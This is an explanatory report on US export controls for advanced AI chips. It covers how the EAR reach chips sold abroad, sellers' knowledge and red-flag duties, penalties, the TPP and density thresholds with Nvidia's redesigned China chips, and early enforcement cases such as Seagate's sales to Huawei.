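# Export limits on AI chips and the chip maker's duty to police resale

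## How American export rules reach a chip after it is sold

An AI chip is a processor that does very large numbers of simple calculations at once, as needed to train and run artificial intelligence models. Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales of the most capable of these chips to China and some other countries. Companies need a licence from the US government to ship them there. The restrictions are part of the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which cover exports of civilian goods with possible military uses and of some military goods. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces the rules.

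The latest chip rule, BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), gives the government's reasoning that advanced models could help an adversary develop weapons, run cyber-espionage or spread disinformation. In this rule BIS writes "SI", for super intelligence, instead of "AI", because Executive Order 14434, *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence*, prescribes the new term. The chips at issue are the same.

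AI chips are small, expensive and easy to resell, so a licence requirement that covered only the first sale would achieve little. American law therefore applies to a chip wherever it goes, and it makes each seller responsible for what it knows about where the chip will go next. How much a seller must find out is a harder question than whether the law covers the chip, and it matters most in cases of diversion, the movement of a chip to an unauthorised user, use or country.

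### The path of one chip

A Californian company that designs a chip but owns no factory sends a layout file to a foundry, a company that makes chips to other firms' designs; the largest, TSMC, is Taiwanese. The foundry prints many copies of the design on silicon wafers, which it commonly owns until delivery, when ownership passes to the designer. The foundry knows its customer and has the design, but it may know nothing about who will buy the finished product. In its guidance to exporters, BIS explains that a foundry can estimate a chip's transistor count by multiplying the transistor density of its process by the area of the die (the piece of silicon that carries the circuit), or can run standard verification tools on the layout file.

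The dies then go to a packager, or OSAT (outsourced semiconductor assembly and test company), unless the foundry does this work itself. The packager mounts one or more dies in a housing, usually beside stacks of fast memory, and tests the result. It typically works for a fee on goods the designer owns. It knows how many dies and how much memory go into each unit, which a foundry that makes only one of the dies may not know.

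The designer then sells the finished chips, often already on circuit boards, to a server maker, which builds them into machines. The designer knows the server maker well, and for a large order it may also know the data centre that will use the machines, because its own engineers help to plan the installation. The server maker sells either to the data centre directly or to a distributor, which may sell to a smaller reseller. Each sale transfers ownership, and the designer knows less about where the chips are and who has them. A distributor has a name on a purchase order and a delivery address, but it does not necessarily know whether the servers are still at that address a month later.

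The last party in the chain of sale is the data centre operator, which owns or leases the servers and rents out their computing power. Only the operator has the full list of customers who log in, and those customers may never own or handle a chip.

A chip's designer can learn from a warranty claim, a repair request or a call for technical help that the chip has ended up somewhere nobody was supposed to send it. But this information is patchy, and a buyer who wants to stay hidden can do without the warranty. The chip may also go from wafer to data centre without ever entering the United States, which raises the question of why American law should apply to it at all.

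### What triggers a licence requirement

BIS's *General prohibitions and determination of applicability* sets out the ten basic bans in the EAR and the facts that decide whether one of them applies to a given transaction. Four of these facts matter for a sale of chips: what the item is, where it is going, who will receive it and what they will do with it. Any one of the four can be enough to make a harmless-looking sale unlawful without a licence. A fifth fact, conduct, covers activities such as financing or freight forwarding for a weapons programme.

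The first step is to classify the item using the Commerce Control List, which assigns a code to each kind of sensitive goods. Chips whose computing performance exceeds certain numerical limits fall under 3A090, and computers that contain them fall under 4A090. Goods that are subject to the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) but not on the list are classified as EAR99, and exporters can send most of them to most places without a license.

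Destination means the country where the goods will end up, whatever port they pass through first. According to Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026), advanced chips needed a licence for roughly 40 countries before November 2026. These included China, Russia and Iran, which belong to Country Group D:5, the countries under an American arms embargo. The chip rules treat Macau the same way. The November rule added Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a higher risk of diversion, but it exempts recipients that have an American headquarters or parent.

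A recipient can trigger the licence requirement through the location of its headquarters or by being on the Entity List. A seller needs a licence to supply advanced chips to a company whose head office or ultimate parent is in a D:5 country or Macau, even if the company takes delivery in Frankfurt. The Entity List covers other goods as well as chips. It is a public blacklist of companies, universities and other bodies that may not receive items under the EAR without a licence, and a committee of several US departments decides who goes on it. A listing does not freeze a company's money or forbid all business with it, but there is often a policy of refusing the licence, and the requirement can apply to ordinary goods that a neighbouring firm could receive without one. The requirement also applies when the listed company is the purchaser or an intermediate recipient rather than the final user.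 BIS does not have to prove an offence before a company is listed. When it warned in May 2025 against letting American chips train certain Chinese AI models, it added that it might list foreign parties even where no export violation had occurred, as the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg reported.

A listed company or one of its former employees can get around a list of names by setting up a new firm with a different name and a clean record. BIS tries to deal with this through the warning signs described below.

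The last of the four is use. A buyer that is on no restricted list and is in an unrestricted country can still be a forbidden customer if it intends to use the goods for a missile programme or a military intelligence service. Since November 2026, forbidden customers have also included data centres abroad that rent large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies. General Prohibition Five, the ban on prohibited users and uses, contains the word "knowingly", but the ban on shipping a controlled item to a restricted country does not, and this difference matters for penalties.

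### Why American law binds a Taiwanese factory

An export is a shipment out of the United States. The EAR also cover reexports, which are shipments from one foreign country to another, and in-country transfers, which are changes of user or use within a single foreign country. Suppose a German distributor buys servers with advanced chips and sells some to a firm in Shanghai. That sale is a reexport and needs a licence. If the distributor sells the rest to the firm's Munich branch, the servers stay in Germany, but the sale still needs a licence because the new user has a Chinese parent. Both requirements apply even though the distributor is German and no American takes part.

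The EAR apply to any chip of American origin. They apply to goods made abroad only if there is some other link to the United States, which can take two forms. First, a foreign product that contains more than a minimal share of controlled American parts is covered when it moves to a restricted country. Second, the foreign direct product rule covers some goods made abroad, and it is the reason the EAR apply to a chip from a foundry in Taiwan.

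BIS's *Foreign-Direct Product (FDP) Rules* include several versions with a similar structure. A product made outside the United States meets the first test if it is the direct product of certain American technology or software. It also meets the test if the plant that made it, or a "major component" of that plant, is such a direct product. A major component is any equipment essential to making the item, including testing equipment. Products from a Taiwanese factory with local owners and staff and mostly Dutch and Japanese machines can therefore meet this test because one essential tool was made with American technology. In practice, every leading foundry depends on such tools.

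The second test concerns what will happen to the product. In the Entity List versions, it is met if the seller knows that a company whose entry carries a particular footnote is a party to the deal, or that the product will go into something that company makes, buys or orders. Even an unfinished wafer counts as a product here. According to Learn Export Compliance's *Understanding the Foreign Direct Product Rule*, BIS first devised this approach for Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications and chip company. In 2022 BIS extended it to Chinese organisations in advanced computing, and wrote further versions for Russia and Belarus within a day of the invasion of Ukraine. Chips above the performance limits have their own version, which used to depend on certain destinations but now applies worldwide. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes that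 the November rule preserved it.

An item can be subject to the EAR without needing a licence. When a Taiwanese foundry ships an advanced chip to its American designer, the chip is subject to American law, and the four facts determine whether that shipment needs a licence. The law applies to the goods regardless of the nationality of the people who handle them. Some foreign courts might not accept so wide a claim, but a foundry has a more practical reason to comply. Washington can cut it off from American machines, spare parts and software, and it could not operate for long without them.

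### Knowledge and the signs of it

Much therefore depends on what a seller knows, and the EAR define knowledge broadly. It includes positive knowledge that a circumstance exists and, in the definition that BIS quoted in 2004, "an awareness of a high probability of its existence or future occurrence". The authorities may infer such awareness from a person's conscious disregard of known facts or wilful avoidance of facts. A seller who strongly suspects that a shipment is bound for China and deliberately avoids asking is legally treated as knowing it.

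This is still a test of the seller's own awareness. In the same 2004 document, BIS proposed adding a "reasonable person" standard, which would have moved the definition closer to carelessness. The older wording has stayed, but it treats "reason to know" as a form of knowing, which gives BIS some room to argue about what a firm must have noticed. The high-probability language has been in the EAR since 1996, according to NYU's corporate compliance blog, but for a long time BIS did not fully use it in enforcement. That has changed. NYU's *From Peanuts to Elephant-Sized Penalties* (2025) describes a settlement that depended on what the exporter had reason to know and calls it an escalation.

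The closest thing to a statement of the seller's everyday duty is BIS's "Know Your Customer" guidance, Supplement No. 3 to Part 732 of the EAR. The guidance starts by allowing the seller to rely on what the customer tells it if nothing suspicious appears in the information that reaches the firm. BIS says the seller then has no duty to "go behind" the customer's representations unless a specific rule requires it.

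A suspicious circumstance, or red flag, ends this freedom. The seller must then inquire into the user, the use and the final country, and reconsider the sale. If there is a good explanation, the sale can go ahead. If doubts remain, the seller should drop the transaction or submit the facts to BIS, for instance in a licence application. A seller who proceeds despite doubts risks a finding that it had knowledge.

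The guidance also says that a company must not "self-blind" to protect itself. Telling sales staff to keep customers from mentioning the final destination would not shield the firm, and BIS would usually treat it as making matters worse. What one employee knows can also count as the company's knowledge. If a regional salesman learns that a reseller's real customer is in Shenzhen, his employer can be liable even if nobody at headquarters has heard of it.

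The January 2026 version of the guidance lists 29 red flags. Many are old and general, such as a small bakery ordering several sophisticated lasers, a customer offering cash for a very expensive machine that buyers normally finance, a freight forwarder listed as the final destination, or a buyer who turns down routine installation or is vague when asked whether the goods will stay in the country. Others fit the chip trade more closely. It is a red flag if a new customer shares senior managers with a company on the Entity List, or asks for a product that the supplier designed for a customer that has since been listed. These two flags are meant to catch listed companies that continue under a new name. Uncertainty about the ultimate owner or user is also a red flag, in particular for goods whose sellers would typically have this information, and BIS gives advanced computing items as an example.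 A chip seller will therefore find it harder than a seller of ordinary hardware to claim it did not know where the goods were going.

In May 2025 BIS added guidance on the diversion of AI chips, with more red flags and recommended checks. According to National Law Review (2026), BIS advised exporters to look more closely at data centres above 10 megawatts. None of these lists is exhaustive, and BIS says the Part 732 guidance neither changes nor interprets the regulations. Prosecutors and enforcement officers can still use it to help show what a company knew, because a company that had five published warning signs in its files will struggle to show that it was unaware of the risk.

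### After the violation: General Prohibition Ten

The bans discussed so far concern future shipments, but General Prohibition Ten also covers what happens after an item ships. It bars anyone from selling, buying, storing, using, financing, transporting or "otherwise servicing" an item under the EAR with knowledge that a violation has occurred, is about to occur or is intended in connection with that item. No licence exception (a standing permission for certain kinds of shipment) can override this ban.

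The prohibition can still apply to goods after a lawful sale. Suppose the chip designer lawfully sold a server to a buyer in Europe, and later learns from a repair request that the machine is now in Shanghai without a licence. Repairing it would violate the prohibition, even though the original sale did not. BIS's guidance likewise counts doubts about an item's licence history as a red flag, and mentions requests to service, install or upgrade the item. The designer must have nothing more to do with the server, but the prohibition does not require the designer to get it back.

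The prohibition applies to everyone along the chain. BIS's *Activities involving items that may have been illegally exported or reexported*, a provision about goods that reached Libya, expressly includes third parties outside the United States. BIS has also warned financial institutions that they could be held to have knowledge if they financed a transaction despite red flags, according to a summary by the law firm Davis Polk. A sale within the United States is not an export, but a seller who knows that the buyer plans to smuggle the goods out still violates the prohibition.

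### Civil and criminal liability

The U.S. Code's *Penalties*, a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, separates criminal from civil liability by the state of mind each requires. A crime requires wilfulness, which courts generally take to mean knowing that the conduct is unlawful. The maximum criminal penalty is a fine of $1 million per violation and, for an individual, 20 years in prison. A convicted person can also forfeit the goods and the gross proceeds, and lose the right to export for up to ten years.

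The civil clause contains no such word. A company that misclassifies a chip and ships it to China without a licence has committed a civil violation even if it made the mistake in good faith. But some of the underlying bans themselves require knowledge. To penalise a firm under General Prohibition Ten, or for a sale to a forbidden user under General Prohibition Five, BIS must show that the firm knew, in the broad sense of the definition, even in a civil case. If someone else diverted a chip maker's product, the dispute will therefore be about the chip maker's knowledge, and strict liability is usually not the main danger.

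The civil maximum is $374,474 per violation or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. eCFR's *Adjustments for inflation to civil monetary penalties* gives the fixed figure, which was set in 2025. It still applies because the government made no inflation adjustment for 2026, as Baker McKenzie's *US Inflation Adjustment for Federal Civil Monetary Penalties Nixed for 2026* explains. The fixed figure hardly matters for AI hardware, because twice the transaction value is higher for any sale above about $187,000. An unlawful sale of servers worth $50 million exposes the seller to a penalty of up to $100 million. BIS can also revoke a company's licences or bar it from exporting controlled goods, which could be worse than any fine for a firm that depends on foreign sales.

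These are the maximum penalties. Under BIS's penalty guidelines, which CustomsMobile reproduces, an investigation may result in no action, a warning letter, an administrative case or a referral to the Department of Justice for prosecution. The statute allows BIS to consider how serious the violation was, how culpable the violator was and whether it cooperated.

### What a chip maker owes

A chip maker must classify its product correctly and obtain a licence where one of the four facts calls for it. It may not ship a chip it knows is headed for a forbidden user, use or country. It must resolve red flags before shipping, and it may not block information that would normally reach it. It also may not service chips it knows were diverted. It has no general legal duty to track every chip for life. The U.S. Code gives the Commerce Department the power to carry out checks after delivery, but a chip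 maker has no right to enter a customer's server room unless a contract grants it.

Licences and particular rules add to this minimum. A licence can carry conditions, such as reports or inspections, and breaking them is a violation in itself. A company must also correct any statement it made to the Commerce Department to obtain a licence, even after the goods have shipped, as soon as it receives information that would show a reasonably prudent person that a material fact had changed. The definition of knowledge lacks this stricter standard. Foundries and packagers have had special procedures for checking their customers since BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025).

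The November 2026 rule goes furthest. A company that sells advanced chips to a foreign data centre must now obtain information about the data centre's own customer checks, including who owns or controls those customers. If the data centre refuses, the law presumes that the seller knows of a forbidden use, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) adds that the seller can escape the presumption by resolving the doubt before the sale, and that it must warn the recipient that a later change to a restricted use will need authorisation. For these sales, the seller can no longer rely on the old concession that it may believe its customer until something looks wrong. The rule also binds those who possess the chips after export, including foreign data centre operators, according to WilmerHale's *US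 Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

The government relies on sellers on the grounds that they know the most about a sale. BIS calls industry a "front line of defense" in its guidance. An official sees a licence application, if there is one, while the seller sees the order, the payment, the delivery address and later requests for help. A question from the seller before shipment also takes much less work than an investigation after the chips have gone.

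Industry objects that this turns companies into investigators of people they do not deal with. Holland & Knight expects a significant new burden on businesses at every level, from chip designers to cloud providers. The objection seems strong when a diversion happens three sales down the line, behind a buyer with genuine papers and a real building, but much weaker when the warning signs were already in the seller's own files. The general rules leave a gap between these cases. They forbid a company to block information that would ordinarily come to it, but they do not require it to create new sources of information, and every new source is another way to acquire knowledge that could make it liable. A chip maker that could build a way to locate its chips but has not done so is probably not blinding itself in the legal sense.

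## The performance limits and the chips built to fit under them

Classifying a chip under 3A090 requires only its data sheet and some arithmetic. A designer can do the calculation before production starts and change the design if the chip would exceed the limits. Nvidia, the Californian company that designs most of the world's AI chips, has done this repeatedly for its Chinese customers since 2022. BIS has moved the limits several times, usually after a new chip exposed a weakness in them.

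### The October 2022 test

BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) required a licence to export a chip to China only if the chip met two conditions. One was that its peak speed in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the bit length of the operation, came to at least 4,800. The bit length is the number of binary digits in each number the chip works on. Halving it roughly doubles the speed of most chips, so the product stays about the same at any bit length. BIS gives the example of 600 trillion operations per second at 8 bits or 300 trillion at 16 bits, both of which come to 4,800.

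To be restricted, a chip also had to exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second (GB/s) or more, counting all its connections in both directions. Traffic between the chip and its own working memory did not count, an exclusion that became important later.

These limits were very close to the performance of Nvidia's A100, its best data centre chip of 2020. The A100 does 624 trillion 8-bit operations a second, which gives a score of 4,992 (624 × 8), and its links to other chips run at 600 GB/s. BIS seems to have set the limits so that any chip at least as good as the A100 would need a licence. The newer H100 was far above both limits.

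The rule restricted only chips that met both conditions, so Nvidia needed to lower only one figure. Within weeks it offered Chinese customers the A800, an A100 whose links ran at 400 GB/s. The H800 followed in 2023, with the H100's full speed at 8 bits and links cut from 900 to 400 GB/s. The regulation also covered chips that were "programmable to have" the higher rate, so Nvidia had to make the reduction permanent rather than use a software setting that the customer could undo.

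The cut in link speed did hamper training. A large model is trained on thousands of chips that must exchange partial results at every step, and slow links leave processors idle. But engineers can reduce the delay by overlapping calculation with communication and keeping the heaviest traffic off the slowest links. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model, released in December 2024, on 2,048 H800s. By October 2023, BIS had already concluded that some chips outside its limits offered "nearly comparable AI model training capability".

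### The October 2023 formula

BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) kept the performance threshold of 4,800 but dropped the link-speed condition. In a reply to public comments in the same document, BIS says the condition remains, but it does not appear in the amended text of 3A090, and National Law Review (2023) lists its removal among the changes. Slower links therefore no longer exempted a chip, and the A800 and H800 now needed export licences.

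The rule also gave the measure of processing a name and a stricter definition, total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

MacTOPS is the peak number of multiply-accumulate computations per second, in trillions. A multiply-accumulate multiplies two numbers and adds the product to a third (D = A × B + C), a step that AI models repeat in enormous numbers. The formula includes a 2 because manufacturers conventionally count each multiply-accumulate as two operations. Data sheets often already list 2 × MacTOPS. For a chip with several processing units, the exporter calculates the TPP of each and adds them up.

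The technical notes give a manufacturer little choice over which figure to use. The speed is the theoretical maximum, taken as the highest value the manufacturer claims in a manual or brochure. If the product of speed and bit length differs between bit lengths, the highest one counts. Data sheets often advertise a doubled speed for "sparse" calculations, in which the hardware skips numbers that are zero, but the formula uses the lower, "dense" figure.

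The 2022 wording used the bit length of the longest input or output, so an 8-bit multiplication with a 32-bit result could arguably count as 32-bit. It also didn't clearly define "operations". After commenters complained, BIS agreed that the calculation was ambiguous and revised it with its technical advisory committee. Now only the inputs to the multiplication determine the bit length.

The H100 performs about 1,979 trillion dense 8-bit operations a second, so its TPP is 1,979 × 8, or about 15,832, more than three times the limit.

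### Why BIS added density

A limit on TPP alone is easy to get round with smaller chips. If a designer split the H100 into four equal chips, each would have a TPP of about 3,958, below the 4,800 limit, and a buyer could connect all four to get nearly the same machine. *Wafer Wars*, an analysis by the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, points to this weakness, and BIS said it added the new measure to stop buyers replacing restricted chips with a larger number of smaller ones.

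Performance density is TPP divided by the applicable die area in square millimetres. The H100's die measures 814 square millimetres, so its density is about 19.4. A chip with a quarter of the H100's TPP and a quarter of its die area would have the same density.

Only logic dies with non-planar transistors, the three-dimensional kind used in all advanced processors, count towards the area. Memory stacks and cheap dies from older processes do not count, so a designer who wants a lower performance density has to pay for more modern silicon or reduce the chip's performance.

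BIS combined the two measures in four cut-offs for data centre chips. Meeting any one of them is enough.

| Paragraph | TPP | Performance density |
|---|---|---|
| 3A090.a.1 | 4,800 or more | any |
| 3A090.a.2 | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| 3A090.b.1 | 2,400 or more, but under 4,800 | 1.6 or more, but under 5.92 |
| 3A090.b.2 | 1,600 or more | 3.2 or more, but under 5.92 |

Data centre chips in 3A090.a need a licence, which BIS would normally refuse for China. BIS described the chips in 3A090.b as less powerful, but still useful for training large systems if the buyer had enough resources. It created a licence exception for these chips called Notified Advanced Computing. An exporter had to notify BIS before shipping to China or another D:5 country and wait 25 days while several agencies reviewed the sale, after which BIS could still refuse it.

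Density does not matter for a chip with a TPP below 1,600. From 1,600 up to 2,400, a chip falls outside 3A090 only if its density is under 3.2, which at the top of that range requires more than 750 square millimetres of silicon. From 2,400 up to 4,800, the density must be under 1.6, which requires more than 1,500 square millimetres. Standard lithography machines cannot print a die much larger than 850 square millimetres in one exposure, so a chip in this range would need at least two very large dies to deliver a fraction of the performance of one H100.

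If an H100 were cut into ten equal chips, each would have a TPP of about 1,583, just below the 1,600 floor, and none would need a licence under 3A090. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, calculates that the H100 exceeds the TPP threshold almost tenfold, which is true of the 1,600 floor but not of the better-known 4,800 threshold. Packaging and connecting ten small chips costs more than making one large one, and data moves more slowly between chips than inside them. BIS may have judged that these drawbacks were enough of a deterrent.

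The new limits also covered chips from other makers. SemiAnalysis lists Intel's Gaudi 2 and Gaudi 3 and the MI250X and MI300 from AMD, Nvidia's main American rival. BIS refused a request to exempt computers that contain a single restricted chip, because an exemption would have let exporters avoid the controls by building chips into larger products.

### The H20 and its margins

Nvidia's next chip for China was the H20. It uses a die the same size as the H100's, but does only about 296 trillion dense 8-bit operations a second. Its TPP is 296 × 8, or about 2,368, and its density is 2,368 ÷ 814, or about 2.9.

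Nvidia almost certainly chose the H20's TPP of 2,368 and performance density of 2.9 to stay under the limits. The TPP is less than half the 4,800 threshold in 3A090.a.1. It exceeds the 1,600 in 3A090.a.2, but the chip's density is well below the 5.92 that provision also requires. The density is high enough for 3A090.b.1, but the TPP is 32 points below the required 2,400. The TPP is high enough for 3A090.b.2, but the density is below the required 3.2. The H20 therefore fell outside 3A090 altogether, and Nvidia could sell it without even notifying BIS.

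Nvidia designed two smaller data centre chips for China at the same time, and they fit the limits just as closely. The L20 does about 239 trillion 8-bit operations a second on a die of about 609 square millimetres, which gives it a TPP of 1,912 and a density of 3.14, just under 3.2. The L2 has a density above 5, but its TPP of about 1,544 is below the floor.

The H20 has about 15 per cent of the H100's processing performance, so customers lost far more with this redesign than with the H800. The export limits no longer covered link speed, and Nvidia gave the H20 the H100's full 900 GB/s. The H20 also had more memory, at 96 gigabytes against the H100's usual 80, and a higher memory bandwidth (the rate at which a processor can read from and write to its memory), at about 4,000 GB/s against 3,350. Chinese companies used the H20 to train models as well as to run finished ones. Tencent, an internet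 company, stated in the documentation of one of its models that it had trained the model on H20s.

### Gaming cards

Graphics cards for computer games use much the same circuits as AI chips, and BIS did not want to restrict an ordinary consumer product more with every generation. Note 2 to 3A090 exempts chips that are not designed or marketed for data centres and have a TPP below 4,800, whatever their density. A gaming chip at or above 4,800 falls into 3A090.a, but the exporter could use the notification procedure, which Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg (2023) expected to affect a small number of high-end gaming chips.

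Nvidia's RTX 4090, then its fastest gaming card, was one of them. It does about 660.6 trillion dense 8-bit operations a second, so its TPP is about 5,285. Nvidia soon offered Chinese gamers the RTX 4090 D, which has about 10% fewer processing cores and a TPP of about 4,700.

The 4090 D uses the same die design as the L20 and has more than twice its TPP. Its performance density of about 7.7 would put a data centre chip in 3A090.a, but as a gaming card it needs no licence under 3A090. The rule classifies a product by what its maker designs and advertises it for, yet a buyer who wants cheap computing power can install gaming cards in a server. Gaming cards lack the fast links and large memories of data centre chips, which limits how far this weakens the controls. BIS invited suggestions for a finer distinction.

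### Memory bandwidth

The 2022 and 2023 limits on processors contain no measure of memory, although memory often determines how fast a chip can run a trained model. A language model produces its answer one word or word fragment at a time, and for each one the chip has to read the model's parameters, the numbers set during training, from memory into the processor.

A model with 70 billion parameters stored at 8 bits each fills 70 gigabytes. To produce each fragment for a single user, the chip must read all the parameters once, which takes an H20 17.5 milliseconds at 4,000 GB/s. The calculation takes about 140 billion operations, which the H20 can do in half a millisecond, so the processor spends almost all its time waiting for memory. The H100 calculates nearly seven times faster but reads more slowly, and needs about 21 milliseconds to read the parameters. On these idealised figures, the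 H20 can produce at most 57 fragments a second and the H100 at most 48.

The H100 overtakes the H20 when many users share a chip, because one pass through the parameters can then serve all of them. The H20's processor becomes the bottleneck at around 37 simultaneous requests, while the H100 can serve nearly 300 before that happens. Training resembles serving many users, since the chip works on large batches of text at once. A TPP limit therefore restricts training more than use. The balance has shifted toward use since 2022, as newer models spend much more computation working through a problem before they answer.

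In December 2024, BIS restricted high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of stacked memory dies placed next to the processor. BIS's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) explains that advanced AI models need the capacity and bandwidth this memory provides. The new paragraph, 3A090.c, covers memory with a bandwidth above 2 GB/s per square millimetre of its area. An HBM3 stack delivers about 819 GB/s from little more than 100 square millimetres, or roughly 7 GB/s per square millimetre, so the limit is far below what AI chips use. Companies had until 31 December 2024 to comply, according to the law firm Squire Patton Boggs' *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules*.

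The limit on high-bandwidth memory (HBM) covers memory that buyers could attach to their own processors. It does not cover HBM already packaged with a processor whose main function is calculation, so the H20 stayed on sale with its 96 gigabytes. The limit affects Chinese chip designers, above all Huawei. The research group Epoch AI estimates that with only Chinese-made HBM, Huawei's output could stay at around 1 per cent of Nvidia's through 2028. It expects the shortage to ease by 2030, when the weaker performance of Huawei's chips will become the main constraint. If Epoch AI is right, the memory limit holds back Chinese supply more than any limit on finished processors does, at least for some years.

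### The letters of April 2025

BIS can stop a product without publishing a new limit by informing a single company that a particular item needs a licence. The requirement then binds that company. In April 2025 the government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to send China the H20, or any other chip that matched the H20's memory bandwidth, its link bandwidth or a combination of the two. AMD received a similar instruction for the MI308, its chip for China.

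The letters required Nvidia to get a licence to sell the H20 in China, even though they did not change the published cut-offs and the chip's TPP was still 32 points below the nearest one. The letters also restored link speed as a criterion, which BIS had dropped in 2023, and for the first time made a finished processor's memory bandwidth a reason to require a licence. Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge for inventory and purchase commitments it could no longer use.

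The ban lasted about three months. In July 2025 Nvidia announced that the government had promised to grant licences, and in August President Trump said that Nvidia would pay the government 15 per cent of its revenue from these sales. By then the Chinese authorities were discouraging companies from buying the chip, and Nvidia sold few. The administration turned to larger chips. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* reports that Trump declined to allow the B30A, a version of Nvidia's Blackwell generation for China, but approved the H200.

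### The January 2026 line

BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) changed how BIS reviews licence applications, but not which chips need a licence. BIS now reviews exports from the United States to China or Macau case by case if the chip has a TPP under 21,000 and a total memory bandwidth under 6,500 GB/s, subject to conditions on supply, customers and testing. For chips at or above either limit, it applies a presumption of refusal.

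BIS names the H200 and AMD's MI325X as examples of chips below the performance limit. The H200 has the same logic die as the H100 and therefore the same TPP. According to the Institute for Progress, the two chips differ in memory, with five HBM stacks on the H100 and six of a more advanced type on the H200.

| Chip | Dense 8-bit operations per second (trillions) | TPP | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | January 2026 line |
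|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H20 | 296 | 2,368 | 4,000 | below |
| Nvidia H100 | 1,979 | 15,832 | 3,350 | below |
| Nvidia H200 | 1,979 | 15,832 | 4,800 | below |
| AMD MI325X | 2,615 | 20,920 | 6,000 | below |
| Nvidia B200 | 4,500 | 36,000 | 8,000 | above |
| Nvidia Rubin | 17,500 | 140,000 | 22,000 | above |

The H200 reaches about three quarters of each limit. The MI325X comes within half a per cent of the TPP limit, so BIS very probably chose 21,000 with that chip's specifications in view, though it gives no technical derivation of the figure. The B200, from the Blackwell generation, exceeds the TPP limit by about 70 per cent, and Rubin, the next generation, exceeds it more than sixfold. The change was still very large for Chinese buyers. The Council on Foreign Relations puts the H200's processing power at over six times that of the H20, and the figures in the table give a ratio of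 6.7.

The 2022 control applied only to chips that reached both thresholds, so Nvidia could avoid it by lowering one number. To qualify for the easier review in 2026, a chip must stay under both limits, so cutting processing performance doesn't help if memory bandwidth stays above the limit. BIS also excluded from this review chips designed solely for export, as Nvidia's earlier China chips were. According to Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips Destined for China* (2026), only models already on the American market when the rule appeared are eligible. Applicants must also explain any change to a model's specifications since its launch.

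### Are fixed numbers the right tool?

Performance limits go out of date quickly. The limit of 4,800 was just below the best chip of 2020, and Rubin is now at about 29 times that level. Whether this is a fault depends on the limit's purpose. One commenter on the 2022 rule quoted Jake Sullivan, then the national security adviser, as saying that the United States could no longer be content to stay "a couple of generations ahead" and wanted as large a lead as possible. BIS confirmed that its controls followed this policy. A fixed limit suits that policy well, because the permitted chip falls further behind the best chips each year without BIS having to act.

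The same freeze works badly for consumer products. Nvidia's RTX 5090, the successor to the 4090, has a TPP of about 6,700, and in time ordinary gaming cards will pass 4,800 as well. BIS answered in 2023 that it would regularly review the controls, including numerical parameters that "over time may need to be reevaluated". It has since revised the rules often, though the January 2026 threshold looks more like a decision about two products than the result of a technical review.

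The complaint about redesign is that manufacturers can work out exactly what to build from a published limit. *Chip Architectures Under Advanced Computing Sanctions* (Ning and Wentzlaff, 2025) treats chip design under the limits on TPP, bandwidth and density as an engineering problem, as any competent design team would. Designing chips to fit the limits is lawful. When a commenter suggested that good compliance programmes made further controls unnecessary, BIS replied that such programmes follow the rules as written, and Nvidia's engineers did no more than that. The main problem with redesign is the time BIS takes to respond. Nvidia sold the A800 and H800 for about a year and the H20 for more than a year before BIS acted, and later limits did not affect the chips that had already arrived.

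However, customers lost more performance with later redesigns. The H800 had slower links but kept all its 8-bit performance, while the H20 lost 85 per cent of it. This was a considerable success for the density rule, although the H20's memory made up for some of the loss. The main alternative to a published number is official discretion, as in the April 2025 letters. Discretion is harder to design around, but companies cannot plan products around a limit they don't know, and one that has met every published limit can be left with billions of dollars' worth of chips it is not allowed to sell.

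TPP is also a theoretical figure. Large training runs commonly achieve less than half of a chip's peak, and the shortfall depends on memory, links and software, which the formula leaves out. The H20 shows how misleading TPP can be as a measure of how well a chip runs models. BIS still had practical reasons to prefer it, because anyone with the specifications can calculate a peak before the chip exists, while a measured score depends on the test program and how hard the manufacturer tries. The January 2026 policy partly addresses the objection by adding memory bandwidth and requiring an independent laboratory to confirm the figures.

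3A090 does less to limit quantity because it applies to single chips. A buyer with enough H20s can match the computing power of any H100 cluster if it is willing to use more electricity, space and connections. An older entry on the control list, 4A003, adds up performance across the processors in a computer. BIS has now set a similar combined limit for rented computing power of 12 million TPP, which National Law Review describes as covering a single data centre or several linked ones.

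## Penalties for sales to blacklisted companies

A chip that stays under every performance limit can still need a licence if its buyer is on the Entity List. Four settlements since 2023 show how BIS punishes sellers who miss or ignore a listing. GlobalFoundries is the only chip maker among the four sellers, and it makes chips to other companies' designs. Seagate makes disk drives, Cadence sells software and hardware for designing chips, and Applied Materials builds machines for chip factories.

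The cases still show what BIS expects of a chip maker, because the ban on supplying listed companies, the foreign direct product rule and the definition of knowledge are the same for every product. GlobalFoundries, Cadence and Applied Materials were penalized over goods in the lowest categories of control, so BIS is unlikely to expect less care from a company that sells restricted AI chips.

### Disk drives for Huawei

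Huawei had been on the Entity List for more than a year when BIS tightened the foreign direct product rule against it in August 2020, so that the rule could cover disk drives made abroad. Only three companies could make hard disk drives. Two publicly announced that they had stopped selling to Huawei, but the third, Seagate, kept selling to it.

According to BIS's *Order Relating to Seagate Technology LLC and Seagate Singapore International Headquarters*, Seagate had assessed only the last stage of its manufacturing, although the rule covers every stage. The laser system that inspected the disks for pits, bumps and particles was based on American technology, and that alone brought the drives under the rule. Seagate also used etching and coating machines from a second supplier. That supplier warned Seagate in January 2021 that using them for Huawei's orders would require a licence, but Seagate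 kept shipping for eight more months.

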